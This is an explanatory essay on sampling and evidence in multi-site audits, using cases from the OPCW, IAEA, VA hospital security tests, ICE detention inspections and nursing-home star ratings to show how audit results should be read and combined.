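If an auditor visits 30 sites chosen at random from a large register and finds no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of all sites are failing, but can't conclude that none are. The exact limit is 9.5%. If 10% of sites were failing, the chance of 30 clean visits would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which is low enough to rule out that rate at 95% confidence. If 5% were failing, the chance would be 21%, so the auditor can't rule out that rate.

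The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean visits, so 60 clean visits give a limit of about 5%, and 300 give about 1%. If inspectors notice only half of the failing sites they visit, the limit for 30 clean visits doubles to about 19%.

On a small register, the limit is easier to state as a number of sites. If ten sites chosen at random from a programme of 40 all pass, the limit is nine failing sites among the other 30. These calculations assume that every site had the same chance of a visit, so they do not apply to sites that an auditor picked by judgement.

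### Eight military medical facilities

The DoD Office of Inspector General's 2020 audit shows what an auditor can conclude without a random sample. The auditors visited eight military medical facilities while 450 were moving under a single agency, the Defense Health Agency. They found security weaknesses at all eight and concluded that the weaknesses "may also exist" at others.

The public version blacks out the names of the eight facilities and doesn't explain how the auditors picked them, so it is safest to treat them as a judgement sample, which can't support a statistical estimate for all 450 facilities. If the auditors had picked the eight at random and found weaknesses at every one, they could have said with 95% confidence that at least 69% of facilities, or roughly 310, had weaknesses. This is because, if the share were 69%, eight random visits would all find weaknesses only about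 5% of the time.

The auditors based "may" on what they found at the eight facilities and on the lack of minimum security standards for all facilities. For electronic door locks, the lack of standards is the stronger reason. Every facility had a procedure for adding people to its door system, but none had one for removing people who no longer needed access. Auditors compared the pharmacy access list with the door system at six facilities and found unauthorised people in all six systems. At one major medical centre, three unauthorised people had used a badge to get into the narcotics vault. Because no rule required managers anywhere in the system to review these lists, the same errors are probably common at facilities the auditors did not visit.

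(The audit's summary gives this result as six of eight. At the other two facilities, staff couldn't print the records from a contractor's system, so the auditors had nothing to compare. Six of the six they tested is the better description.)

The argument is weaker for backup generators. Three of the eight facilities had none, and four of the other five failed to protect their generators or fuel tanks. But a written standard for fences already existed, and the causes were local, so these failures are little evidence about the fence at another base. One Army facility lacked the money for a better fence, and at a Navy medical centre somebody had left a large door to the energy plant open.

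The inspector general recommended security inspections at every facility under the agency's control, and the agency agreed. A small judgement sample can show, at little cost, that a problem is real and worth a census.

### How the chemical weapons inspectorate draws its sites

The OPCW has far more factories to watch than it can visit in a year. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) counted 4,278 inspectable "other chemical production facilities", the Chemical Weapons Convention's term for sites that make organic chemicals not on its control lists. The 2015 budget allowed 169 inspections of these sites, or about 4%. At that rate, visiting each one once would take 25 years.

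The treaty requires OPCW to choose sites at random. When these inspections began, OPCW first drew a country, with equal odds for each, and then drew a site within it. A factory in a country with two sites was therefore 200 times as likely to be chosen in a given draw as one in a country with 400. Since 2008, OPCW has drawn sites in one step, with odds that depend on both the country and the factory.

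The current method, in use since 2012, gives each factory a relevance score, which is meant to show how useful the site could be to a weapons programme:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants at the site that make organic chemicals.
- M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 if it makes less or more.
- G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product.
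- P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise.
- A is 1 if nobody has inspected the site in ten years. Otherwise it is the number of years since the last inspection, divided by ten.

A site with four plants, 5,000 tonnes of output, a G of 3, a phosphorus plant and no earlier inspection scores 8 × 3 × 3 × 7 × 1 = 504. If inspectors had visited it two years ago, it would score about 101. A single-plant site that makes 50,000 tonnes of a simple product can score 1.

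OPCW then sorts each country's uninspected sites into three equal pools by score. It draws 85% of first-time inspections from the top pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom, and keeps a fourth pool for repeat visits. In 2015, 34 of the 169 inspections were repeats. Within a pool, half of a site's chance depends on how many sites its country has and the other half on the scores. Both halves use square roots, which keeps the largest countries from getting nearly all the visits. In the half based on site counts, a country with 400 sites in a pool gets 11 points and a country with 4 sites gets 2.

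The results for 2022 are mixed. High-scoring sites made up 22% of inspectable sites but 40% of planned inspections, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be visited as a lower-scoring one. Most of that difference came from which pool a site was in. Within the top pool, scores had little effect, and low-scoring sites made up 14% of the pool but 25% of the inspections drawn from it. One likely reason is that OPCW forms the pools country by country. The top third of a country's sites can have low scores, and small countries get more points per site.

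OPCW accepts this loss partly because its members want inspections spread across countries. Each year it aims to inspect at least half of the countries that have inspectable sites, and preferably 60%. Its 2022 plan covered 42 of 79, or 53%. Each country's yearly inspections are also capped at three plus 5% of its declared sites in the two least sensitive categories, or at 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites can get at most eight. When a country reaches its cap, OPCW moves the extra inspections to other countries.

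The number of visits also depends on the budget. OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections of all types for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW pressed for 241, the usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How the nuclear inspectorate draws items

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Much of its sampling happens inside a site, where a store may hold hundreds of similar containers. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes the aim as detecting, with a required probability, the removal of one "significant quantity" from a group of items. This is roughly the amount needed for a bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium.

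The arithmetic is the same as for failing sites. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. Somebody who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four of them, so N is 200 and D is 4. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of opening at least one empty container can use the approximation

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the chance of missing that they will accept, here 0.1. This gives 87.5, so they check 88 containers.

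A careful thief might instead take 10% from each of 40 containers. D is then 40 and a random check of 12 containers is enough, but only if the instrument can detect that a tenth of the contents is missing. A quick check that shows only whether a container is empty would find nothing. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers this mix of methods. Similarly, in a building with 300 doors, an auditor can try many handles and test a few alarms properly.

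Since 2001, the IAEA has also put more emphasis on the "State as a whole" when planning across sites (IAEA, 2022), so what inspectors do at one site depends more on what they know about the rest of the country.

### Why unpredictability deters

UK government (2016) guidance to companies describes the chemical inspections as intended to deter violations. Whether they do depends on what a site's managers expect. A fixed rotation and a random draw can both visit each site about once every three years, with the same total number of visits. Under a fixed rotation, the managers of a site visited this year know that they could let the guards go for the next two years without an inspector finding out. If the auditor instead draws a third of the sites at random each year, every site has a one-in-three chance of a visit each year, including the year straight after a visit, so managers can never count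 on a year without one.

Some visits should also go to low-risk sites. OPCW publishes its scoring formula, so any factory can work out roughly which pool it is in. If OPCW never inspected the bottom pool, a company planning something illegal would try to look like a bottom-pool site. OPCW describes its 85/10/5 split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. It can publish the formula because chance still decides which sites it inspects.

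The ceilings make visits more predictable. A country that has had its maximum by October knows that no more routine visits to these sites can come until January. Too few repeat visits have the same effect, because a factory that has passed its first inspection can then expect to be left alone for years.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. With a 4% yearly chance of a visit, a company that could gain $1 million from a violation in a given year will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than $25 million when caught, or $50 million if inspectors notice only half of violations. A fine is unlikely to be that large, though exposure as a chemical weapons producer might well cost the company more. Advance warning weakens deterrence further, because a factory of this kind gets at least 120 hours' notice, according to India's National Authority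 for the CWC (2024). Five days is enough to clean a room but probably not to remove a production line.

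## Gathering evidence at a site

The result of a site's audit depends on what the auditor accepts as proof that the site meets a standard. The easiest proof to get is the site's own statement, or *self-report*. For most security standards, the strongest is a *covert test*, in which an undercover investigator tries to do something that security should stop. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, for the standard that staff keep nonpublic doors locked.

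| Evidence | What the auditor learns | How the standard could still be unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A manager answers "always" | The manager hasn't tried the doors lately |
| Documents | The site has a locking policy and a signed log | A guard signs the log without walking the route |
| Announced visit | Every door the inspector tries is locked | Staff locked them that morning |
| Unannounced visit | Which doors are locked at that hour | Somebody props a door open the next day |
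| Covert test | Whether a stranger gets in, and whether anyone reacts | The investigator tried only a few of the doors |

The order doesn't hold for every standard. An undercover visitor can't find out when a generator last had its monthly test, so the log is better evidence for that standard.

### Self-report

With self-reports, the overseer handles only one form per site, so this method can reach far more sites than any other. In 2021, US agencies reported on about 11,000 individual buildings, roughly 70% of their total, in the ISC's annual questionnaire. GAO's *Federal Facilities* (2023) examined how the committee used the answers.

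GAO found that the ISC did not verify whether agencies had put recommended protections in place or documented the risk when they chose not to. The questionnaire asked how often staff documented accepted risks, on a scale where "sometimes" meant about 25% of the time and "usually" about 75%, but not how many recommended protections a building had added or refused. ISC officials told GAO that agencies were responsible for tracking their own buildings and that the committee had too few staff to verify everyone's answers.

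Another agency's records suggest how much the questionnaire could miss. The Federal Protective Service protects about 9,000 civilian federal buildings. In fiscal years 2017 to 2021, it made more than 25,000 security recommendations at nearly 5,000 of them. The tenant committees approved 27% of the recommendations and didn't respond to 57%. By September 2022, the service had recorded about 1,500 as carried out, or 6%. The true share may be higher if some buildings acted without replying.

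Some committees stayed silent for ordinary reasons, such as a departing chair not passing on the letters. Inspectors also told GAO that members may be reluctant to put their names to a rejected recommendation. Overseers should expect the same reluctance on any form that asks managers to admit a weakness.

Self-reports are a cheap way to find problems, but they are poor evidence that a site has none. A reported problem is more believable than a report of compliance, since few managers invent problems at their own sites. The ISC used self-reports sensibly when low scores on prohibited items led it to write new guidance on those items.

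### Documents

The ISC has since started to check the answers against paperwork. In a pilot completed in May 2024, it found that the selected facilities largely failed to document the risk when they left out a necessary protection. GAO closed both of its recommendations after the ISC made this change and added questions about whether agencies had carried out recommended protections. Agencies still answer the new questions themselves, so the document checks are the bigger improvement.

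Reviewing documents takes skilled staff time but little travel. The ISC planned reviews at over 100 facilities in 2024, about 1% of the number that reported on themselves in 2021. Documents can show that a policy exists, who approved a decision and when a test took place. They can also make a site look better or worse than it is. A hospital with a complete file may have a back door that doesn't lock, and a home with a gap in its generator log may have a working generator.

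In the years before GAO tested its hospitals, VA had two good records on paper, one of them from its police inspections. Every three years VA checks each of its police stations for training records, equipment and complete incident reports, and accredits those that score 75% or more. In August 2025, according to GAO, 132 stations (95%) were accredited, four were provisionally accredited and three were not.

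The other record was VA's goal of closing 95% of the security gaps identified in its building plans. VA met this goal overall in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, but it calculates the figure from the construction projects that headquarters approves. If a hospital lacks 1,000 feet of fence and headquarters approves its project to build all of it, the project scores 100% for that gap, even before Congress funds it or construction begins. The goal also leaves out weaknesses that appear only in VA's separate risk assessments. It reasonably measures whether planners account for security, but it can't show whether a hospital is secure.

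### Announced visits

An announced visit requires travel, and both sides have to prepare. Leigh Ann Searight, a senior official in the VA inspector general's office, told Federal News Network that its teams usually spend a few months planning an audit and hold several meetings with VA before they arrive. Giving notice is useful because the person with the keys and the person who understands the alarm system will both be there.

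Advance notice of an inspection makes checks on locks and cleanliness much less reliable, because staff can put those right before the inspector arrives. It has little effect on the reliability of checks on generators, fences and the number of cameras.

*Inside ICE’s Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), includes an account of this kind of preparation at the Prairieland Detention Facility, an immigration detention centre in Texas. Leqaa Kordia, who was held there for a year, told POGO about fresh paint, a new water cooler and pancakes at breakfast around the time of an inspection in December 2025. She said she told the inspectors about dirty water and poor medical care. Their report gave the site the top rating, "Superior", with no violations, and recorded that all 38 detainees they interviewed were satisfied. The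 company that runs Prairieland denied all the allegations in POGO's article. Kordia's account is one person's word against the company's, and the inspection can't settle the dispute if staff had prepared the site before the inspectors arrived.

The Adelanto detention centre in California is a better-documented case, because two bodies inspected it about two months apart. In July 2025 the California Department of Justice found that the centre had too few medical staff and failed to provide timely treatment, even in emergencies. In September inspectors from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains people in deportation cases, recorded no violations for medical care. It seems likely that the two teams looked for different things or judged them differently, though the centre could have improved in between.

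### Unannounced visits

The VA inspector general's office skipped its usual advance notice when it reviewed security at VA hospitals, telling VA leaders only on the day its teams arrived. It sent 37 teams, about 150 auditors and criminal investigators in all, to 70 facilities. The teams visited 33 sites on the first day and finished all 70 within a week. They walked each main building and tried every door they could.

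Searight gave these results:

- The teams tried almost 3,000 doors and found almost 17% of the nonpublic ones unlocked.
- Of 374 public doors, 23% had no camera and 87% had no guard, police officer or other attendant.
- Across the 70 facilities, 19% of cameras did not work, and at over 24 facilities about a fifth or more were broken.
- One team went through an unlocked nonpublic door, followed the corridor and ended up in an intensive care unit.

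The visits took about two person-weeks per site, assuming everyone worked the full week, and the office stopped much of its other audit work to free the staff. The teams had expected to check 30 to 40 doors per facility, but some facilities had more than a hundred at ground level.

Surprise also wears off quickly. Searight's teams noticed that results had changed "a little bit" by the third day, because staff at the first sites had warned the others. If auditors visit sites in random order, they can estimate how much a warning improves a site's score by comparing first-day and third-day results. First-day results better reflect normal conditions, so auditors should report them separately. A warning does little to fix broken cameras or police staffing shortages, and on average 33% of police jobs were vacant at the 70 facilities.

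The door results also show why a standard needs exact wording before sites are marked against it. Subtracting the 374 public doors leaves about 2,600, or 37 per facility. If each of those had a 17% chance of being unlocked, independently of the others, only one facility in a thousand would have every door locked. In practice, careless sites probably account for many of the unlocked doors, so more sites than that would have every door locked. Even so, most hospitals would fail the standard "all nonpublic doors are locked", while many of them would pass "at least 80% are locked" on the same evidence.

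### Covert tests

The undercover blade test at 30 VA medical facilities was part of a larger GAO study published in April 2026. The VA system has over 1,300 sites in 18 regions. GAO chose the 30 from six of those regions, picking a mix of hospitals and small clinics in rural and urban areas, with a range of security levels. The investigators arrived without notice and ran up to three tests at each site.

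| Test | Sites tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry in a multi-tool with a blade over 2.5 inches, in a backpack | 30 | Staff detected it at none |
| Drink from a bottle labelled vodka in a waiting room for at least five minutes | 26 | Staff confronted the investigator at one |
| Enter nonpublic rooms | 16 | Investigators got in at eight |

Two of the 30 sites had metal detectors. One detector was not in use. The other sounded an alert, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. GAO ran the drinking test, using bottles that held no alcohol, at 26 sites and judged it unfeasible at the other four. In eight of the tests, VA police or guards were nearby and did not act, and in nine the investigators saw no security staff.

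Investigators entered rooms including staff offices, patient treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors stopped them at five sites, and at two others staff questioned them after they got in. At the remaining site they reached staff areas but found other doors locked.

Getting into half the sites fits reasonably well with the inspector general's finding that 17% of nonpublic doors were unlocked, because an intruder needs only one unlocked door. If 17% of doors are unlocked and an investigator tries four, the chance that at least one opens is 53%.

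Covert tests have serious drawbacks. They require trained investigators and legal authority, and a test with a weapon could become dangerous if a guard reacts. Each visit covers only a few standards. GAO tested two prohibited items and some doors, so it learned nothing about generators or fire exits. Tests also don't show why a site failed, and GAO needed interviews and VA risk data to look for causes.

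### Why a site can meet the standards and fail the test

Neither VA policy nor the ISC standard requires metal detectors, so the 28 sites without them could follow every rule and still miss a blade. Managers at two VA medical centres worried that detectors would slow visitors down or make the place less welcoming. A third centre had recently installed a weapon detection system after staff raised safety concerns and a patient died by suicide with a gun. The chief executive of the Cleveland Clinic, a private hospital group, said that it confiscated 30,000 weapons in 2023 using detectors in its emergency departments.

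Equipment also does little if staff don't respond to it. At the site where the alarm sounded, an inspector with a checklist could have marked "metal detector installed and working" as met, while the covert tester would have marked "staff stop prohibited items" as not met. Both marks would be accurate, and an auditor deciding where to spend money needs both, because this hospital needs training or more guards rather than another machine.

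VA's own regulation bans blades longer than 3 inches, but GAO used the stricter federal limit of 2.5 inches. A manager who knew only VA's rule might have allowed some blades that GAO would count as failures. This can't explain the 30 results, however, because nobody at any site found the blade and measured it.

In June 2026, VA gave GAO a plan for carrying out the full ISC standard. Under the plan, VA aims to measure its security performance by the end of June 2027.

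### What 30 failures out of 30 prove

GAO chose the 30 sites by judgement, so it calls its tests "not generalizable" and gives no failure rate for VA as a whole.

The tests show that the weakness existed at 30 sites in six regions, so it isn't the fault of one bad hospital. If staff at these sites had caught 10% of attempts to bring in a blade on average, GAO would have had at most a 4% chance of getting through all 30 times. The true average at these sites was probably lower.

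Generalizing from these sites to the other 1,270 or so requires judging what caused the results. GAO chose sites for variety, not for a record of trouble, and no VA facility is required to use detectors, so it is reasonable to expect that most would miss a blade in a backpack. The evidence about doors is weaker because investigators tried them only where they saw an opportunity, and some buildings have better locks than others.

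One failed test is also weak evidence of how secure a site is. A hospital that stops half of all intruders will fail a single test half the time. An overseer who wants to rank hospitals by covert tests would need to test each one several times, and by the second or third visit staff would be watching for testers.

### When inspectors look less

Differences between inspectors can distort a ranking of sites, and changes in how often or how closely they inspect can distort a trend. US immigration detention is a current example. GAO's *Immigration Detention*, published in November 2026, reports that ICE added over 40 facilities that hold people for more than 72 hours between April 2025 and April 2026. The average number of people detained each day grew by more than half, to 61,817. Between fiscal year 2024 and July 2026, three of the four Department of Homeland Security (DHS) bodies that inspected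 these sites changed how often they did so or stopped. *GAO Urges ICE To Weigh Risk Of Facility Inspection Changes* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that two of the four cut back or ended their inspections.

ICE's Office of Detention Oversight, the main inspecting body, used to inspect every facility with ten or more detainees twice a year. According to Bureaucracy Times' *ICE Loosened Inspections and Dropped a Funding Safeguard as Detention Grew 52%* (2026), which draws on GAO's full report, the office now visits ICE-only facilities once a year and jails that ICE shares with local authorities once every two years. Smaller facilities inspect themselves, which provides the weakest kind of evidence. The office's inspections fell from 194 in fiscal 2024 to 102 in fiscal 2025. A separate detention ombudsman stopped inspecting in January 2026 after receiving no funding.

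ICE wrote in a March 2025 memo that the new approach would reduce the burden on the companies and local governments that run the sites and make it easier to obtain detention space. GAO found that ICE had not used evidence, such as its own data on deficiencies, to assess how the changes affected conditions. DHS agreed with GAO's two recommendations to do so and asked GAO to close them as already carried out. GAO refused because ICE had supplied no evidence that it had assessed the combined changes (IANS, *ICE inspections fall as detention expands*, 2026).

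CBS News' *More than a dozen immigration detention facilities have gone over a year* (July 2026) found that 15 of the 45 facilities holding 500 or more people had not been inspected in over 12 months. Some may be within ICE's rules, since a shared jail can now go two years between inspections, but all 15 still have outdated or blank rows in a table of sites and standards. A DHS spokesperson told Bureaucracy Times in November that ICE "regularly conducts inspections" and that external agencies also audit its facilities, but the department did not provide the inspection figures the outlet had asked for.

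Over the same years, recorded conditions seemed to improve. POGO compiled 500 initial inspection reports on 174 facilities and found that the average number of violations fell by nearly 70% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The share of inspections that ended in a "Superior" rating fell after 2022, doubled between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and reached about 74% in fiscal 2026.

An invented example shows how such a fall can happen while conditions get worse:

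| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 | 130 |
| Actual deficiencies per site | 10 | 12 |
| Sites inspected | 100 | 65 |
| Share of deficiencies that inspectors record | 80% | 50% |
| Deficiencies recorded | 800 | 390 |
| Recorded per inspection | 8 | 6 |
| Actual deficiencies | 1,000 | 1,560 |

The recorded total falls by 51% while the actual total rises by 56%. Dividing by the number of inspections, as POGO did, corrects for fewer visits but not for inspectors recording a smaller share of the problems, and that smaller share alone lowers the average here from 8 to 6.

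Fewer inspections alone therefore can't explain POGO's 70%. Real improvement could be part of the explanation, but there is evidence for other causes. ICE used six different sets of standards in fiscal 2026, and some of them require less than older ones did. The 2011 standards required a state laboratory to test a facility's water every year, while the 2026 standards require neither yearly testing nor a state laboratory. The average number of violations dropped sharply when facilities switched to a set of standards that the US Marshals Service issued in May 2025, according to a CBS News analysis that POGO describes. The same analysis found that recorded violations at larger facilities had risen since fiscal 2025.

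The choice of sites also affects the failure rate. Every facility that failed an inspection in POGO's data was a shared jail, and ICE now inspects shared jails half as often as its dedicated centres. Failing grades would become rarer under this schedule even if the jails stayed the same. About 10% of 113 inspected facilities failed in fiscal 2023, one of 102 inspections resulted in a failing grade in fiscal 2025, and none had in fiscal 2026 by late July.

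A death in custody is harder to leave out of a record than a failure to test the water. ICE reported 33 deaths in 2025, the most in over two decades. The detained population also grew quickly, so the total doesn't prove that the risk to each person rose. Still, the total is difficult to reconcile with a 70% fall in violations. The count also has limits, because ICE announced in June 2026 that it would stop reporting deaths that occur shortly after release.

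To tell whether conditions have improved or inspectors have just looked less, an overseer can compare only the sites that inspectors visited in both years, under the same standards and with the same amount of notice. ICE's inspectors recorded 12 deficiencies at Delaney Hall in New Jersey in 2025 and 22 in September 2026, according to Scripps News' *ICE inspection flags 22 deficiencies at private New Jersey detention center*. A reader can't tell how much of the rise is due to worse conditions without knowing whether the inspectors used the same checklist and spent the same amount of time there on both visits.

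## Combining site counts into one result

After the site visits, an overseer has a table of marks and must give a result to people who won't read it. The usual result is the share of standards met, but programmes in very different condition can have the same share.

### Three programmes that score 95%

Suppose an auditor returns to the invented programme, visits all 40 sites, and finds that all 25 standards apply at each one. The auditor marks 950 of the 1,000 cells as met, so the combined result is 95%, however the 50 failures are spread across the sites.

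Suppose 40 sites are each checked against 25 standards, and 50 of the 1,000 checks fail. The number of sites that meet every standard depends on how the failures are spread. If each check has a 5% chance of failing, independent of the others, the chance that a site meets all 25 standards is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so about 11 sites would do so. If all 50 failures are at two sites, those two meet no standards and the other 38 (95%) meet all of them. If all 40 sites fail the same standard, perhaps because headquarters sent them the same faulty alarm, and ten of them also fail another, no site meets every standard.

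| | Failures scattered by chance | Failures at two sites | Failures on two standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards met | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sites meeting everything | About 11 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Worst site | About 21 of 25 met | 0 of 25 met | 23 of 25 met |
| Sites failing the most-failed standard | About 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Failures on the three most critical standards | About 6 | 6 | 0 to 50 |

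Real records tend to fall between the scattered and the concentrated patterns. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* (de Wet, McKay and Bowie, 2012) examined the care of 2,398 patients with diabetes at nine general practices in Scotland. Between 83% and 98.5% of the patients had received each item of recommended care, such as a flu vaccination, but only 58% had received every item. If the misses had been independent, fewer than half would have received every item, so some patients were missing several items at once.

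Companies that handle payment cards must meet every requirement of the industry's security standard. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that 55.4% of companies assessed by Verizon were fully compliant in 2016. Companies that failed an interim assessment that year lacked 13% of the controls on average, according to Information Security Buzz. Multiplying the 44.6% that failed by 13% gives about 6% of controls missing overall. The 2016 results can therefore be summarized fairly as either about 94% of controls in place or about 45% of companies failing.

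### Which summary to use

Each row of the table answers a different question:

- The share of standards met shows how much of the required work is done. It suits budgets, because each failure is a repair that somebody has to pay for.
- The share of sites meeting everything shows at how many places the auditor found nothing wrong.
- The worst site's count shows how bad conditions get, and where to send help first.
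- Failures per standard show which problems headquarters could fix once for everybody. Forty sites with the same faulty alarm need one new contract.
- Critical failures show what can't wait. The figure depends on who chose the critical standards, just as a weighted score for one site depends on who chose the weights.

Researchers often pick one of these without explaining why. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 145 studies that combined several measures of care into one. Of these studies, 59% used the share of items delivered and 33% used all-or-none scoring, which gives credit only for patients who received every item. Only 25% of the studies gave a reason for their choice.

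According to the review, all-or-none scoring makes sense when doing part of the job doesn't produce the result, or when nearly everyone scores so high on each item that partial credit can't separate good providers from poor ones. Both conditions are common in security. A fence with a hole in it, for example, meets the first condition because it doesn't keep intruders out.

However, all-or-none scores fall as the list of standards grows, for the same reason that few VA hospitals would have every door locked. A site also gets no credit for cutting its failures from ten to one. A pass mark below 100% is a compromise, but the result then depends heavily on the mark chosen. Of the ten sites in the programme's first audit, seven met at least 75% of their applicable standards, three met at least 90% and two met all of them.

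### When one weak site is enough

Suppose ten sites each hold a copy of the same secret, such as a weapon design. A thief needs only one copy. If each site has a 5% chance of a weakness that the thief could use, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one is weak is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The average site is 95% likely to be sound, but an average is of little use to the owner of the secret, who needs to know the chance that at least one site fails. That chance is 64% with 20 sites and 87% with 40. To bring it down to 5% for ten sites, each site would have to cut its own chance of failure from 5% to about 0.5%. Keeping fewer copies may be cheaper, since with three sites at 5% each, the chance that at least one fails is 14%.

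The 40% risk applies to a thief who can find out which site is weak. A thief who picks a site at random and gets one attempt has a 5% chance of success.

The same problem arises when sites pass things to each other. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies*, give the example of bombs that entered the FedEx and UPS delivery networks through an airport in Yemen with poor security. Good screening at other airports does little about a parcel already in the system.

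This also weakens each site's reason to improve. In the ten-site example, a site that eliminates its own chance of being weak lowers the overall risk by only about 3 percentage points, from 40% to 37%. If the other nine sites each had a 30% chance of being weak, the same effort would lower the risk by 0.2 points. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, showed that identical firms often have two stable outcomes, one where everyone invests in protection and one where no one does. An overseer can get sites to the better outcome by setting a minimum for all of them.

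### When failures share a cause

The 40% depends on the sites being independent, and they often aren't. Engineers who study nuclear plants use the term common-cause failure for several components failing from a shared cause. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, advises looking for groups of components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because they have a high potential to fail together. Sites that buy the same locks or use the same guard company are a similar group.

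PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the simplest model, which assumes that a shared cause makes every unit in the group fail. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of weakness at each site come from such a cause and the other 3 from local mistakes.

| Source of the 5% weakness at each site | At least one of ten sites is weak | All ten are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Local mistakes only | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
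| 2 points shared, the rest local | 28% | 2% |
| Shared cause only | 5% | 5% |

When ten sites hold the same secret, a shared cause of failure lowers the chance of a leak, because the sites tend to fail together instead of at separate times. But a shared cause makes failure much more likely for a system of ten sites that back each other up, since that system fails only if all ten sites do, which a shared cause can bring about. Most real shared causes affect only some of the sites, so the true figures usually lie between the rows.

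Shared causes also change what an auditor should do after finding a problem. If weaknesses come only from local mistakes, finding one at a site leaves the next site's chance of having it at 5%. In the middle row, that chance rises to about 42%. Counting failures per standard is the easiest way to notice shared causes, and a standard that many sites fail is a reason to check the rest immediately.

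### Limits for sites nobody visited

Suppose the auditor visited only ten of the 40 sites, picked them by judgement, and found that seven met every standard. If all 30 unvisited sites fail at least one standard, 7 of the 40 sites meet them all, or 17.5%. If all 30 meet every standard, the total is 37 of 40, or 92.5%. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere between those limits.

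The gap between the limits, 75 percentage points, equals the share of sites nobody visited. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this kind of analysis to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had tried the idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative.

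Inspecting the same ten sites more carefully wouldn't narrow the range. Similarly, *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election* (2024) notes that in opinion polls, answers from people who respond are uninformative about people who don't, "whatever the sample size may be". To narrow the range, an auditor has to visit more sites or make an assumption and defend it.

A modest assumption about the unvisited sites can narrow the range a lot. If the auditor chose the ten sites for their record of trouble, the other 30 are probably at least as good, which raises the lower limit to 70%. If headquarters steered the auditor towards its best sites, the others are probably no better, and the range becomes 17.5% to 70%. So an audit report should explain how the auditor chose the sites, even when no statistical projection is possible.

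Wide limits can still settle a decision. *Bounding MrP* (2026) notes that one end of the range is sometimes enough, because it describes the worst case for a policy question. If a law requires 95% of sites to meet every standard, the upper limit of 92.5% proves that the programme is breaking it. The same limits would not show whether the programme met a 50% requirement.

### How trends mislead

Changes in inspections can distort a trend, as in immigration detention. A change in which sites are visited can reverse it. Suppose the programme has 20 large sites that each meet 80% of standards and 20 small ones that each meet 98%. In the first year the auditor visits eight large sites and two small ones, and the average is 84%. By the second year every site's score has fallen by one percentage point, but the auditor visits two large sites and eight small ones, and the average rises to 93%. Averaging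 the large and small sites separately, then giving each group equal weight, would show the real change, a fall from 89% to 88%.

Similarly, if headquarters adds five new standards that no site meets yet, the 95% programme drops to 79% (950 of 1,200) without any site getting worse. An overseer can avoid confusion by marking sites against both the old and new lists in the year of the change.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which rates US nursing homes from one to five stars, had measured antipsychotic drug use from the homes' own assessments of residents, and decided to add insurance claims. CMS's memo *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) gives a national rate of 14.64% under the old method and 16.98% under the new one. A reader who didn't know the method had changed could think that drug use had risen by about a sixth. In the same memo, CMS dropped the oldest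 of three inspections from each home's rating, which changed the ratings of about 20% of homes.

A home can also lose a star when its score stays the same. LeadingAge Ohio's *You Asked... We Answered* (2026), from an association of care providers, explains that in July 2026 CMS raised the thresholds for its quality stars by half of the average national improvement since January 2025. If the average score had risen by 20 points, the thresholds would rise by 10, and a home that gained only 5 points could lose a star. This keeps pressure on homes to improve, but the stars can't show whether a home is better than it was two years ago.

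### What happens when money depends on the count

Nursing homes also provide good evidence of what happens when a count affects income. CMS starts with the stars from on-site inspections, then adds or subtracts stars for staffing and for quality measures such as the rate of serious falls. Between 2009 and 2013, the homes reported both themselves. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) covers 1,219 homes in California over those years. Homes with three stars overall averaged $10.44 in profit per patient per day, and homes with five stars averaged $16.88. A home with three stars from inspectors could reach five through its own reports, and 125 homes did.

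The share of homes reporting four or five stars on quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, while the inspection stars stayed flat. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* explains that CMS assigns inspection stars by ranking homes within each state, so their distribution would stay flat even if every home improved. The gap therefore doesn't show that the reported gains were false.

The correlations are better evidence. Self-reported and inspection stars correlated at only about 0.2 in the same year, and self-reports didn't predict better inspections the next year. This doesn't prove cheating either, because inspectors may look at different things. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), the published version of the study, identified 6% to 8.5% of the suspect homes as likely to have inflated their ratings.

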